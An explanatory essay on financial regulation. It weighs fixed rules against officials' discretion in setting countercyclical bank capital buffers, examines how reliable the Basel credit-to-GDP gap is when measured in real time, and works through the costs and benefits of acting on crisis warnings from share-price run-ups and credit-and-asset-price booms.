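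Their reasoning implies that discretion becomes more attractive as officials gain protection from pressure, and that a rule becomes more attractive as the measurement of risk improves. Whether Kowalik's preference for a rule still holds given their doubts depends on how much less accurate the rule is than informed judgement and how strongly officials tend to delay.

An illustrative example shows how the two trade off. Let the error be the difference, in percentage points, between the buffer that banks have to hold and the one that would have been best. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the average harm is

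loss = variance of the error + bias²,

where the bias is the average error. Suppose a rule relies on a crude indicator but is right on average, whereas officials read the evidence better but tend to set the buffer too low.

| Policy | Variance of the error | Size of the bias | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Discretion, strong inaction bias | 0.36 | 0.9 | 1.17 |
| Discretion, weaker inaction bias | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

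The officials' readings are much more accurate in both cases, yet the rule is better when their bias is 0.9. The two policies are equally good at a bias of 0.8, because 0.36 + 0.8² = 1. If a change in the financial system raised the variance of the rule's error to 1.5, discretion would be better at any bias below about 1.07.

The formula assigns equal harm to a buffer that is one point too high and one that is one point too low. Missing capital in a crisis probably does more damage than surplus capital in a quiet year, so inaction bias is probably worse than the table suggests. But a known bias can be partly corrected. If officials always set the buffer 0.9 points too low, the law could add 0.9 points to whatever they choose, although they might respond by setting the buffer even lower.

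### Crude rules in a complicated system

Critics of rules would say that the table makes rules look better than they are, because a variance of 1 assumes that the indicator keeps its meaning. An indicator may respond to household mortgages but miss the short-term borrowing of investment funds. It may also fail once lenders change how they finance themselves or, as Goodhart's law suggests, move business into areas it doesn't measure. *Rethinking Countercyclical Financial Regulation*, a legal article written after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, proposes to limit avoidance by extending automatic rules across the market, from bank capital to securitisation and the collateral that traders must post. Wider coverage leaves fewer ways to lend outside the rules, but it requires more formulas, each of which could be wrong.

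A designer can also prepare for being wrong about how the economy works. Rubio and Verona looked for buffer rules that perform acceptably across a wide range of models of the whole economy, rather than perfectly in one. The resulting rules respond mildly to the cycle, and the loss of performance from choosing them is moderate. That is encouraging for an authority that doesn't know which model to trust, but the rules offer less protection against a change that none of the models includes.

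Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued in *The dog and the frisbee* that complicated systems often call for simple rules. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee by running at a speed that keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant, without needing to calculate wind speed or rotation.

Their statistical argument is about overfitting. A model with many adjustable parameters can match a short history closely by treating accidents as patterns, but it then predicts badly. They cite research on investment in which dividing money equally among assets did better than an optimised portfolio unless the investor had more than 3,000 months of data, about 250 years. Large banks calculate their capital requirements by estimating thousands of parameters, often from 20 to 30 years of loan data, which barely covers one crisis cycle.

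Haldane and Madouros tested the idea on about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 of these banks as failed because they went into resolution (an orderly winding-up or rescue by the authorities) or needed government intervention. They compared each bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets with its leverage ratio, which weights all assets equally. A bank with $4 of capital and $100 of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If risk weights reduce those assets to $40, its risk-weighted ratio is 10%. The failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', while the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

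Among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the ranking was reversed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Risk may be easier to calibrate for small, simple banks. Or, because American banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, they may have been encouraged to buy riskier assets, since such a rule requires no more capital for these than for safe ones. If the second explanation is right, a simple rule lost some of its value because banks adapted to it.

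A further test used five standard signs of a bank's health: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. Haldane and Madouros estimated a model from a random sample of American banks, used it to predict failures among 4,279 others, and repeated the exercise 10,000 times. With samples of 100 banks, the full model did worse than any of its five indicators alone, and worse than assuming the same chance of failure for every bank. With samples of 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of liquidity.

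Haldane and Madouros's tests are good evidence against complicated formulas estimated from few cases, and countries have far fewer crises to learn from than the United States has failed banks. They are weaker evidence for an automatic countercyclical buffer, because they examine which banks failed in one crisis, whereas a buffer rule has to indicate when a country's banks need more capital. Haldane and Madouros also estimated the model on some banks and checked it on others from the same crisis, which provides little evidence on whether a simple indicator would still work after the financial system changed. They also thought that choosing simple rules relies heavily on experienced people. Their results are about as consistent with having a supervisor watch a few simple measures as with replacing the supervisor with a formula.

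### Guidance, explanation or more capital

Guided discretion, the Basel Committee's approach, combines an indicator with officials' judgement. The error-and-bias example gives a reason to expect this combination to do better than either part alone. Suppose authorities set the buffer at a weighted average of the level the rule prescribes and the level officials would choose, and that the errors in the two are unrelated. Even with the strong bias of 0.9, a 46% weight on the officials' choice produces a loss of 0.54, compared with 1.00 for the rule and 1.17 for discretion, because averaging partly cancels the errors and reduces the bias. The gain is smaller if officials' largest errors coincide with the indicator's. With perfectly correlated errors, the lowest possible loss is 0.84. The calculation also assumes that officials give the indicator a fixed weight, whereas guided discretion leaves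 them free to ignore it.

A "comply or explain" arrangement restricts officials more than guided discretion does. VoxEU's *Rules vs discretion in macroprudential policies* describes hybrid regimes in monetary policy that limit discretion through transparent and accountable decisions. For capital buffers, authorities could publish a rule and override it only rarely, with an explanation. The most important difference arises when officials fail to agree. Suppose the buffer is at zero and the formula gives 1.5%. Under guided discretion, a divided committee leaves the buffer at zero, but under comply or explain, the buffer rises to 1.5% unless the committee acts to stop it.

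The weak point is the explanation officials give for overriding the formula. Every boom has features that earlier booms lacked, so officials who want to avoid tightening can usually find a respectable reason, and outsiders may be unable to tell for years whether it was a good one. The arrangement has all the faults of a rule if officials never dare to override the formula, and it differs from ordinary discretion only in requiring more paperwork if they override it in every boom.

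Permanently higher capital removes the need to decide when to raise requirements. Money and Banking's *Time-varying Capital Requirements* favors higher capital requirements that in effect fall automatically in bad times over requirements that officials vary at their discretion. It would keep stress tests, in which supervisors estimate how banks would fare in a severe downturn. The tests involve some hidden discretion, because supervisors can make the imagined downturn harsher for property lending when prices look too high. But banks expect the tests, and the decisions involved are more routine than a vote to raise the buffer.

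The drawback of a permanent buffer is that banks also hold the extra capital in quiet years. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Variable Capital Rules in a Risky World*, the burden of a buffer depends on how it affects credit and on whether regulators can predict when they will need it. Suppose there is one crisis in twenty years, a buffer of 2.5 points would save 100 when it hits, and each point of capital costs 1 a year. A permanent buffer costs 50 and has a net benefit of 50. A buffer that officials impose for only four years costs 10, so its net benefit is 90 if those years include the crisis. If officials have a probability q of choosing the right years, the expected net benefit is 100q − 10, and the permanent buffer is better whenever q is below 60%. If capital costs half as much, that threshold rises to 80%.

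The comparison assumes that banks can use the permanent buffer when losses arrive. If they may never fall below it, the buffer protects their creditors but does little to keep them lending. The buffer also does not protect lenders that the rules do not cover. Agur and Sharma observe that banks may have performed better during the pandemic than in 2008, but that authorities had to rescue market-based finance again.

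Agur and Sharma recommend establishing a strong permanent regime first and adding a varying layer where conditions allow. They do not think the varying layer can make up for a weak permanent regime. A strong permanent regime, however, limits the damage from bad timing. If banks need 2.5 points of extra capital in a crisis and already hold 2 of them permanently, they will be 0.5 points short if officials fail to act, instead of 2.5.

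## Credit gaps recalculated with the data available at the time

Whether a rule does better than officials' judgement depends partly on how large the rule's errors are. Economists have measured these errors for the credit-to-GDP gap, which underlies the Basel Committee's suggested buffer rate, by recalculating past gaps with only the data officials would have had at the time. In the United States, the later corrections were about as large as the gap itself. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements reply that the gap is meant to warn of crises, and that it can do so even if later estimates of it differ.

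### From credit statistics to a buffer rate

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out how to calculate the ratio of credit to national income and its long-run trend. Credit covers all borrowing by households and non-financial firms, including bonds and loans from abroad, so banks cannot lower the figure by moving their lending to investment funds.

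The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard method for drawing a smooth line through an uneven series. If cₜ is the ratio in quarter t and mₜ is the trend, the filter finds the values of m that minimise

Σ(cₜ − mₜ)² + λ Σ[(mₜ₊₁ − mₜ) − (mₜ − mₜ₋₁)]².

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the ratio, and the second grows when the trend's slope changes. λ is the weight on the second sum. Economists who study business cycles usually set it at 1,600 for quarterly data. The Basel Committee chose 400,000, roughly 1,600 × 4⁴, on the view that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles.

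This makes the trend very stiff. If the trend rises by 1 point in one quarter and by 1.1 points in the next, the 0.1-point change in its growth adds 400,000 × 0.1² = 4,000 to the total, as much as a 63-point gap between the trend and the ratio in a single quarter. With λ at 1,600, the same change adds 16, as much as a 4-point gap.

An economist looking back can fit a two-sided trend once to the whole series, so the trend for 2003 depends on credit in 2008 as well as in 1998. Officials in 2003 had only the earlier figures, so the Basel Committee prescribes a one-sided trend. Each quarter, authorities fit the filter to the data up to that quarter and keep only the last point.

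The guide rate is zero for a gap of 2 points or less and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets for a gap of 10 points or more. In between it rises in a straight line:

guide rate = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer rate of 1.25%, or $6.25 billion of capital for a bank with risk-weighted assets of $500 billion. If later data raise the estimated trend by 3 points, the gap shrinks to 3 points, the rate to 0.31% and the capital to about $1.6 billion. If the trend falls by 3 points instead, the gap becomes 9 points, the rate 2.19% and the capital about $10.9 billion. If the initial gap were 15 points, either revision would leave the rate at its maximum.

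The Committee chose the two thresholds based on past crises. It wanted the rate to rise above zero two to three years before a crisis, reach its maximum before major crises, and stay at zero in normal times. It illustrates the formula with British figures for the first quarter of each year.

| Year | Credit-to-GDP ratio | One-sided trend | Gap | Guide rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 117.1 | 118.5 | −1.4 | 0% |
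| 2004 | 121.4 | 121.1 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 2005 | 127.3 | 124.3 | 3.0 | 0.31% |
| 2006 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2007 | 143.6 | 133.3 | 10.3 | 2.5% |
| 2008 | 152.5 | 139.4 | 13.1 | 2.5% |
| 2009 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The Committee dates the British crisis from the third quarter of 2007. If officials had acted on each figure one quarter late and given banks a full year's notice, the requirement would have been about 1.3% in the second quarter of 2007 and 2.4% in the third, so most of the buffer would have arrived just in time. Between early 2003 and early 2007 the ratio rose by 26.5 points, but the trend, which is the estimate of its normal level, rose by 14.8 points, more than half as much.

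### What American officials would have seen

In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), both then at the Federal Reserve Board, asked how the US credit gap would have looked with the data available at the time. They took their method from Orphanides and van Norden (2002), who had tested estimates of the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce.

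Edge and Meisenzahl collected 63 vintages of the credit-to-GDP ratio, one for each quarter from the second quarter of 1995 to the end of 2010. A vintage is the entire series as it stood at one date. They calculated three versions of the gap for each quarter. For the end of 2001, for example, the true real-time estimate uses that quarter's vintage. The quasi real-time estimate uses the end-of-2010 vintage but discards everything after 2001. The final estimate uses the whole end-of-2010 vintage.

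The true and quasi real-time estimates differed from the final one by similar amounts, so statistical agencies' revisions to credit and income data explain little of the error. Most of the error comes from estimating the trend, and faster or more accurate statistics would barely reduce it.

The estimated trend is unreliable at the end of the series, where the filter has observations on only one side. Suppose credit has grown quickly for two years and the gap is 6 points. If credit then stays high, a trend fitted ten years later will be higher in those two years, and the gap may shrink to 3 points. If credit falls back, the later trend will be lower and the gap will grow. Officials could calculate the final gap in advance only if they knew what credit would do next.

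Since data revisions mattered so little, Edge and Meisenzahl could use quasi real-time estimates for a longer period, 1980 to 2010, and compare eleven ways of estimating the trend. The table shows five of them. Noise is the standard deviation of the revisions divided by that of the final gap. An alarm is a gap in the top tenth of its distribution.

| Trend | Noise | Real-time and final gaps have opposite signs | Real-time alarms that the final gap confirms | Final alarms already visible in real time |
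|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 26% | 11% | 39% | 100% |
| Cubic curve | 111% | 39% | 21% | 30% |
| Hodrick–Prescott, λ = 1,600 | 119% | 38% | 15% | 33% |
| Hodrick–Prescott, λ = 400,000 | 74% | 27% | 40% | 91% |
| Band-pass filter, cycles of 6 to 60 quarters | 97% | 32% | 0% | 0% |

For every method except straight-line and quadratic trends, noise was about 75 to 150% of the signal. With most methods, the real-time and final gaps had opposite signs 25 to 40% of the time, so officials would have thought credit was above trend when it later appeared to be below, or the reverse. No method had more than 40% of its alarms confirmed.

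The Basel version was among the better ones, but its revisions still had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Where the guide raises the buffer rate with the gap, an error of that size changes the rate by about 1.5 percentage points. The final gap was also 2.6 points lower on average than the real-time one.

Waiting for another year of data would not have helped much. Revisions to the Basel version over the first year had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so most of the correction came later. After one more year of data, 62% of the alarms still held, but only 40% held in the full series. An authority that checked its estimate again at the end of the banks' notice period would often have confirmed an alarm that later data overturned.

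A trend can have small revisions and still be wrong. The straight-line trend had the smallest revisions, but a statistical test by Edge and Meisenzahl indicated that the American credit-to-GDP ratio does not return to any fixed line, so a gap measured from one is misleading.

With λ at 400,000, the errors were mostly false alarms. The real-time gap was high in 91% of the quarters in which the final gap was high, but it was also high in many other quarters. False alarms are the less harmful error if too little capital in a crisis does more harm than too much in a quiet year.

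### The price of two false alarms

Real-time estimates from many of the methods would have supported a buffer between 2001 and 2003, although the final estimates do not. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated the cost of acting on the real-time figures in the fourth quarter of 2001 and the second quarter of 2003. They assumed a buffer of up to 2 percentage points on top of the 10% capital ratio that American banks needed to count as well capitalised. This size is realistic, because the Basel Committee's annual figures for the American gap imply guide rates of about 1.7% in 2001 and 2.1% in 2003.

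In late 2001, banks with ratios below 12% would together have been $24.4 billion short. Earlier research had found that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each dollar by which they fall short of the capital they want. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of about $45 billion. For a higher estimate, Edge and Meisenzahl used research in which a shortfall against a regulatory requirement cut lending by $3.16 per dollar. They also assumed that banks would build a safety margin of one further point, which would raise the shortfall by $34.4 billion. The reduction is then

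24.4 × 3.16 + 34.4 × 1.86 ≈ $141 billion.

For 2003 the range is $53 billion to $162 billion. The higher estimates equal 7.6% of new lending in the 2001 quarter and 8.9% in the 2003 quarter. Loan interest rates would hardly have changed.

The timing in 2001 would have been especially bad, because the recession ended in that quarter. Inflation-adjusted bank lending was flat over the following year. With the buffer and the safety margin, it would have shrunk about as much as it did after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09.

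The threefold range shows how much depends on how banks respond, and they can also meet a capital requirement by issuing shares or retaining profits. Edge and Meisenzahl did not estimate the benefits of the extra capital. They accepted that officials would use judgement and might not tighten in a recession, but officials who believed the warning could have seen the recession as a further reason to protect banks.

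### Judging the gap by the crises it precedes

In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (2014), Drehmann and Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements defended the indicator against this criticism. They agreed that later data change the trend but rejected the gap calculated with those data as a standard of accuracy. They argued that because the buffer is meant to protect banks before losses arrive, the real-time gap should be judged by whether it is high before crises.

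They scored indicators by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that an indicator was higher in a randomly chosen quarter that preceded a crisis by, say, three years than in a randomly chosen quarter that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and a score of 1 is perfect. In data for 26 countries from 1980 to 2012, the credit gap scored best of six indicators between five and two years before a crisis. The debt service ratio, which is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, scored best closer to the crisis.

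Drehmann and Tsatsaronis then compared one-sided and two-sided gaps in a panel of 53 countries. The two-sided gap did better only in the last year before a crisis, when it would be too late to give banks full notice of a higher requirement. At longer horizons the one-sided gap gave much better warning, probably because credit usually keeps growing until the crisis, which raises a trend fitted afterwards and makes the early years of the boom look less unusual.

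This changes the verdict on one of Edge and Meisenzahl's false alarms. The Basel Committee dates the American crisis from the third quarter of 2007. In its figures, the one-sided American gap averaged 9.3 points in the year to mid-2003 and stayed at or above 6.9 points until the crisis began. An alarm in the second quarter of 2003 came about four years before the crisis, within the range in which Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found the gap most useful. The alarm of late 2001 came almost six years before it and is harder to defend.

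The designers knew about many of the crises when they chose the formula, which also weakens the good score. They picked thresholds that worked for past crises, and the smoothing value of 400,000 is the one that gave the best forecasts. Quast (2022), in *Basel III Credit-to-GDP Gaps and the Origins of Their Unreliability*, cites a 2017 European Central Bank review that found the gap's record less clear when tested only on data from after the period used to fit the model. Even the 2010 figures include clear misses. Germany's gap averaged −11 points in the year before its 2007 crisis, which the Basel Committee attributes to German banks' exposures abroad.

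Drehmann and Tsatsaronis also conceded that a long boom gradually raises the trend, so the gap can shrink while debt remains high. In their data, the Dutch gap signalled a crisis from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008. In the Basel Committee's earlier figures, the Dutch gap averaged at least 10 points in each of the five years before that crisis. The figures probably differ because they use different measures of credit, so relying on a single series is a further source of error.

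The gap also depends on when the data start. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis generated 100 artificial series and recalculated each gap without the first five years of data. After ten years, the original and recalculated gaps still commonly differed by up to 4 points. The differences were smaller in real data, and after ten years they usually left the buffer rate unchanged, because many gaps were far below 2 points or far above 10. A sudden change in the statistics affects the gap for longer. Japan's credit series jumped by about 10 points of national income in 1998 because the compilers changed their method, and an uncorrected jump of that size would distort the gap for more than twenty years. *Credit where credit is due*, published by SEACEN, a research centre for Asian central banks, makes the related criticism that the trend relies heavily on data from the distant past.

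### Tightening in a recession

Repullo and Saurina (2011), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, quantified the objection that a mechanical rule could tighten in a recession. This objection would apply even if later data never changed the trend. They compared the gap with economic growth in seven large economies from 1986 to 2009. The average correlation with growth was −0.21 for the gap and −0.19 for the buffer rate it implied. The gap therefore tended to be higher when growth was lower, except in the United States.

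The credit gap is slow to close in a downturn, partly because firms can still draw on loans that banks have already promised, while income falls at once. Measuring the gap against a trend adds to the delay, because a ratio far above its trend takes time to return to it. In Britain, the gap was larger in early 2009 than at any time in the boom.

The correlations probably overstate the problem. Repullo and Saurina applied the smoothing value of 400,000 to annual data, which made their trend almost a straight line. The Basel Committee used 1,600 for Saudi Arabia, the one country for which it had only annual figures. Partly because their trend was so straight, Repullo and Saurina's gap for Britain was −19.5 points in 1999 and 31.4 in 2008, whereas the Committee's was about −7 in 1999 and between 13 and 19 in 2008.

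With quarterly data for 53 countries, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found a correlation of only −0.08. It was −0.06 when they counted only periods in which the gap exceeded 2 points, and 0.02 when they also left out crises and the two years after each one. They justified the last step by saying that officials would have released the buffer by then. The policy should work that way, but a critic of discretion would dispute the assumption that officials recognise the crisis and act promptly.

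Drehmann and Tsatsaronis also thought that Repullo and Saurina focused on the wrong cycle, because the buffer deals with credit booms and busts, which last longer than ordinary business cycles. They admitted that the gap had sometimes indicated a need for more capital in the middle of a recession and that following it would meet strong political resistance. They expected the economic cost to be modest, citing estimates that a one-percentage-point increase in capital requirements lowers national income by 0.1 to 0.2%.

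One proposed fix divides credit by a five-year average of income, so that a sudden recession raises the ratio less sharply. This reduces wrong signals in recessions, but Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found that it slightly lowers the gap's overall score. Using different indicators for building up capital and releasing it is more promising. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found in 2011 that the gap was the best guide to building up capital, while other indicators, such as the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, were better guides to releasing it. Repullo and Saurina preferred to abandon the gap and adjust minimum capital requirements according to economic growth. That would loosen the requirements in recessions, but growth gave worse early warnings than the gap in the comparison of six indicators.

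### Cycles that the filter creates

The economist James Hamilton argued in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2018) that the filter can produce cycles that are not in the data.

Suppose a country's credit ratio rises or falls by one point each quarter on the toss of a coin. The ratio has no normal level, so there is no true gap to measure. A straight line fitted to thirty years of this data will still leave long swings above and below it, which look like credit cycles. A line fitted to sixty years will tend to leave longer swings. Charles Nelson and Heejoon Kang showed in 1981 that the length of such swings depends on the length of the sample. The Hodrick–Prescott trend becomes a straight line as λ approaches infinity, so the risk of finding these false cycles grows with λ.

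A λ of 400,000 is also hard to justify statistically. In the model behind the filter, λ is the variance of the cycle divided by the variance of changes in the trend's growth. Quast cites Hamilton and Leff (2020), who calculate that a value of 400,000 implies the ratio regularly changes by up to 5% within a quarter. Since 1947, the standard deviation of the American ratio's quarterly growth has been only about 0.9%.

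Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman of the Bank for International Settlements tested several alternatives. According to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*, they accepted that the filter has drawbacks, including "spurious dynamics", but found that the proposed solutions had problems too. Like Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, they focused on how well the gap warns of crises. An indicator with a poor statistical foundation can still be high before most crises.

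Lof and Jylhä's *Mind the Basel Gap* (2019) helps explain how that is possible. Using international data and simulations, they found that the one-sided gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over sixteen quarters. The British figures fit this well, as the two measures rise together, though their levels differ. The four-year change was 14.3 points in early 2003, 20.0 in 2006, 26.5 in 2007 and 44.0 in 2009, while the gap was −1.4, 6.2, 10.3 and 23.8.

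Borio argued that officials don't need a forecast to build capital, because they can tell when credit is well above its usual level. The credit gap is weak evidence for that, because it doesn't reliably measure the usual level. Officials can still use it to see, at the time, that credit has grown much faster than income for several years, which has often preceded crises.

Edge and Meisenzahl treated the estimate made with the full series as final. Quast, an economist at Germany's central bank, showed that revisions are a bigger problem than they had found. Quast recalculated the credit gaps of 43 countries as each new quarter of data arrived and found that the gaps kept changing after the first three years, by which time errors from the end of the series should have settled. In 37% of cases, the estimated sign of the gap later changed. When new data changed the implied buffer rate, the change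 averaged 0.73% of risk-weighted assets, nearly a third of the usual maximum.

To find the cause, Quast applied the Basel method to 5,000 simulated series of each of three kinds. One kind wanders without returning to a fixed trend. The method behaved much like fitting a straight line. In Belgium, the real-time gap indicated a need for extra capital from the mid-1990s to 2005, and in Brazil from 2008 until 2017 or 2018. Later estimates for the same years put credit well below its trend.

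Defenders of the one-sided gap can answer that officials base each quarter's decision on that quarter's estimate, so later revisions cannot change the warning they received. This is correct, but officials also have to defend their decisions. A bank that had to raise capital because of a gap of 6 points can recalculate that gap three years later, get −1 point, and ask why it should believe the next estimate.

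Quast's alternative is the change in the ratio over two years, minus the average of past two-year changes. In Britain the ratio was 121.4 in early 2004 and 134.3 in early 2006, so the two-year change was 12.9 points. A later boom or bust can't alter that number, although statistical agencies might correct the underlying data. In Quast's tests this measure changed sign less often, and revisions to the buffer rate were small.

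A two-year change can be a stable measure and still a poor warning, because it misses debt that built up earlier. If the British ratio had stopped rising in early 2007 and stayed at 143.6, the two-year change would have been zero by early 2009, even though borrowers still owed as much relative to national income. The four-year change would still have been 16.3 points. An authority that used the two-year change would need another way to monitor debt that had stopped growing but was still outstanding.

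In its 2026 guidelines, the Basel Committee still refers authorities to its 2010 calculation and expects them to publish the gap regularly. It also lets them construct other measures of credit, so a central bank could publish a two-year change next to the official gap and explain which one it had followed.

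## Forecasting tests for bubbles and banking crises

Even if the credit gap is flawed, officials could act on another signal that gives early enough warning without too many false alarms. Economists have tested two simple ones on long historical records. When an industry's share prices have doubled in two years and risen far more than the market, a crash follows within two years about half the time. When credit and asset prices have both grown unusually fast for three years, a banking crisis follows within three years about 40% of the time. Neither signal shows exactly when the crash or crisis will come, and both raise many false alarms, so their value depends on how much harm it does to act when no crisis is coming.

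### Crashes after sharp rises in share prices

Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and denies that anyone has found a reliable way to identify one. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested his claim in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), using American industries from 1926 to 2014 and foreign industries from 1985 to 2014.

In their 2017 draft, Greenwood and colleagues looked for American industries whose shares had returned at least 100% over two years, both in total and relative to the market. They also required a return of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. They found 40 run-ups. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% at some point in the next two years. The table shows how often a crash followed, with lower and higher thresholds for comparison.

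| Return over the past two years | American industries that crashed | Foreign sectors that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

The last row is based on only 15 American run-ups and 51 foreign ones. Four of the 40 American run-ups were part of the technology boom of the late 1990s, so the 40 are not all independent evidence.

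Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over the two years after the signal, while the 19 others gained 46%, so an investor who held all 40 would have roughly broken even. Among the industries that did not crash, health care shares doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years.

This result matters more to a supervisor than to an investor. Investors who sold at every signal would have missed gains as well as losses, but a supervisor who wants banks to survive a crash needs to know how likely a large loss is. The risk of a crash can more than triple after a signal that offers investors no profit on average, so they have little reason to sell, even though Greenspan expected them to act on any reliable measure of bubbles.

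The signal is a poor guide to when a crash will begin. In the American crashes, prices on average peaked five or six months after the signal, having risen by another 30%. But in nine of the 21 crashes the fall began within three months, and the industry lost 41% in the first year. In the other twelve it gained 22% in that year. Abroad, the same rule flagged German technology shares in March 1998, 23 months before their peak, and Swiss ones in the month of their peak.

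Greenwood and colleagues then asked whether other features of a run-up distinguish the ones that crash. In the American data, crashes more often followed run-ups in which price growth sped up in the second year, prices became more volatile, many firms issued shares, and the shares of younger firms rose most. Heavy trading, which people often take as a sign of a bubble, was just as common in the run-ups that did not crash. Fast sales growth did not distinguish the two groups either.

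None of this shows that investors were irrational. A crash in one industry's shares also does not necessarily do much damage to the economy, as the mild recession after the technology bubble showed.

### Booms in credit and asset prices

In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues studied banking crises in 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They took their crisis dates from a list by Baron, Verner and Xiong, which includes episodes in which bank shares fell by more than 30% and many banks failed, or in which short-term lenders panicked and withdrew their money from banks. By this definition, a crisis began in about 4% of country-years.

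Credit growth alone predicts crises only weakly. When three-year growth in private debt relative to national income is one standard deviation above average, the chance of a crisis in the next three years is 5.3 percentage points higher. The relationship is much stronger when asset prices have also risen fast. Greenwood and colleagues put a country in the "red zone" for businesses when three-year growth in business debt relative to income is in the top fifth of all country-years and share price growth is in the top third. The household version uses household debt and house prices. To reach the top fifth, business debt must have risen by at least 9 percentage points of national income, or household debt by at least 7.6.

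The chance of a crisis starting from the business red zone is 13% within one year, 27% within two and 45% within three. The chances from the household red zone are 14%, 26% and 37%. In normal times, the three-year chance is about 7%. If business debt has grown just as fast but share prices are in the bottom third, the three-year chance is only 19%.

A stricter signal gives fewer false alarms but misses more crises. The table compares several versions, including a "yellow zone" that requires only that debt growth be in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

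| Signal | Warnings with a crisis in the next three years | Crises with a warning in the previous three years | Quiet years with a warning in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zone, businesses | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| Red zone, households | 37% | 48% | 16% |
| Red zone, either | 36% | 64% | 21% |
| Red zone, both | 79% | 16% | 3% |
| Yellow zone, either | 20% | 82% | 59% |

The business red zone first appeared an average of 2.9 years before the crises it signalled, and the household red zone 3.7 years before. Either lead would give officials time to recognise the boom, vote for a higher capital buffer and give banks a year's notice. But the warning can also come very early. The United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis came in 2007. If a crisis must follow within three years, the 2002 and 2003 warnings count as false alarms, although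 officials who had acted on them would have had good reason to feel vindicated.

Some crises come from abroad. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007, and its credit gap had been far below zero. But about a third of the countries in the sample were in each zone that year, and when Greenwood and colleagues added these worldwide shares to their model, Germany's estimated chance of a crisis within three years was 37%. Its crisis began in 2008. Nine of the 50 crises came without even a yellow warning, and seven of those followed soon after an earlier crisis, when debt and prices were unlikely to be booming. Officials would need different indicators to judge the risk of another crisis soon after the first.

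### What a warning is worth

Because crises are rare, most warnings from even a fairly accurate signal are false alarms. Suppose the risk of a crisis is 4% a year, and a signal flags 80% of crises and raises a false alarm in 20% of quiet years. In 1,000 country-years there will be 40 crises, of which the signal flags 32. It also flags 192 of the 960 quiet years. Only 32 of the 224 warnings, or one in seven, will be correct.

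More generally, if p is the yearly risk, h the share of crises flagged and f the share of quiet years with a false alarm, then

chance of a crisis after a warning = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f].

One chance in seven may still be enough to justify acting. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and let L be the loss that acting avoids when a crisis does come, after subtracting the cost of the measure. Acting on the warning pays on average if

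L × 1/7 > C × 6/7, or L > 6C.

A modest capital buffer passes this test easily. On the higher estimate that Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cited, holding one extra percentage point of capital for a year on a false alarm would cost 0.2% of a year's income, so the buffer would have to save more than 1.2% of a year's income in a crisis to be worthwhile. Greenwood and colleagues reviewed earlier research and put the total cost of a crisis at about 150% of a year's income, because output usually does not return to its previous trend. The buffer would therefore pay for itself if it reduced the cost of a crisis by more than about 0.8%.

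If an interest rate increase caused a recession that cost 5% of a year's income, however, it would have to save 30% of a year's income, or a fifth of the cost of a crisis, to be worthwhile. Greenspan had good reason to want much better evidence than one chance in seven before using such a remedy.

Real signals can be less accurate than this example. When Greenwood and colleagues loosened the business signal until it caught 80% of crises, it raised false alarms in 47.8% of quiet years. At a yearly risk of 4%, that lowers the chance that a warning is followed by a crisis in a given year to about one in fifteen. To justify acting on a warning, the loss avoided would have to be more than 14 times the cost of a false alarm. The chance looks higher over a longer period, since 21% of these warnings preceded a crisis within three years.

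The same rule helps officials decide how early to act. If they already respond when either sector is in the red zone, responding in the yellow zone too would catch another 18% of crises, but they would also act on false alarms in another 38% of quiet years. At a yearly crisis risk of 4%, the extra responses are worthwhile only if the loss avoided is at least about 50 times the cost of a false alarm. Responding only in the red zone is worthwhile at about eight times. A small increase in capital may be worth making in the yellow zone, but officials should have stronger evidence before taking measures that noticeably slow the economy.

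Greenwood and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a forceful measure that lowers income by 1% for two years if no crisis is coming and makes a crisis 30% less severe if one is. The loss avoided is 45% of a year's income, 22.5 times the 2% cost of a false alarm. They calculate that officials should therefore act once the chance of a crisis within three years exceeds 31%, which would catch 68% of crises. Doing almost nothing would make sense only if the measure reduced the severity of crises by about 2% or less.

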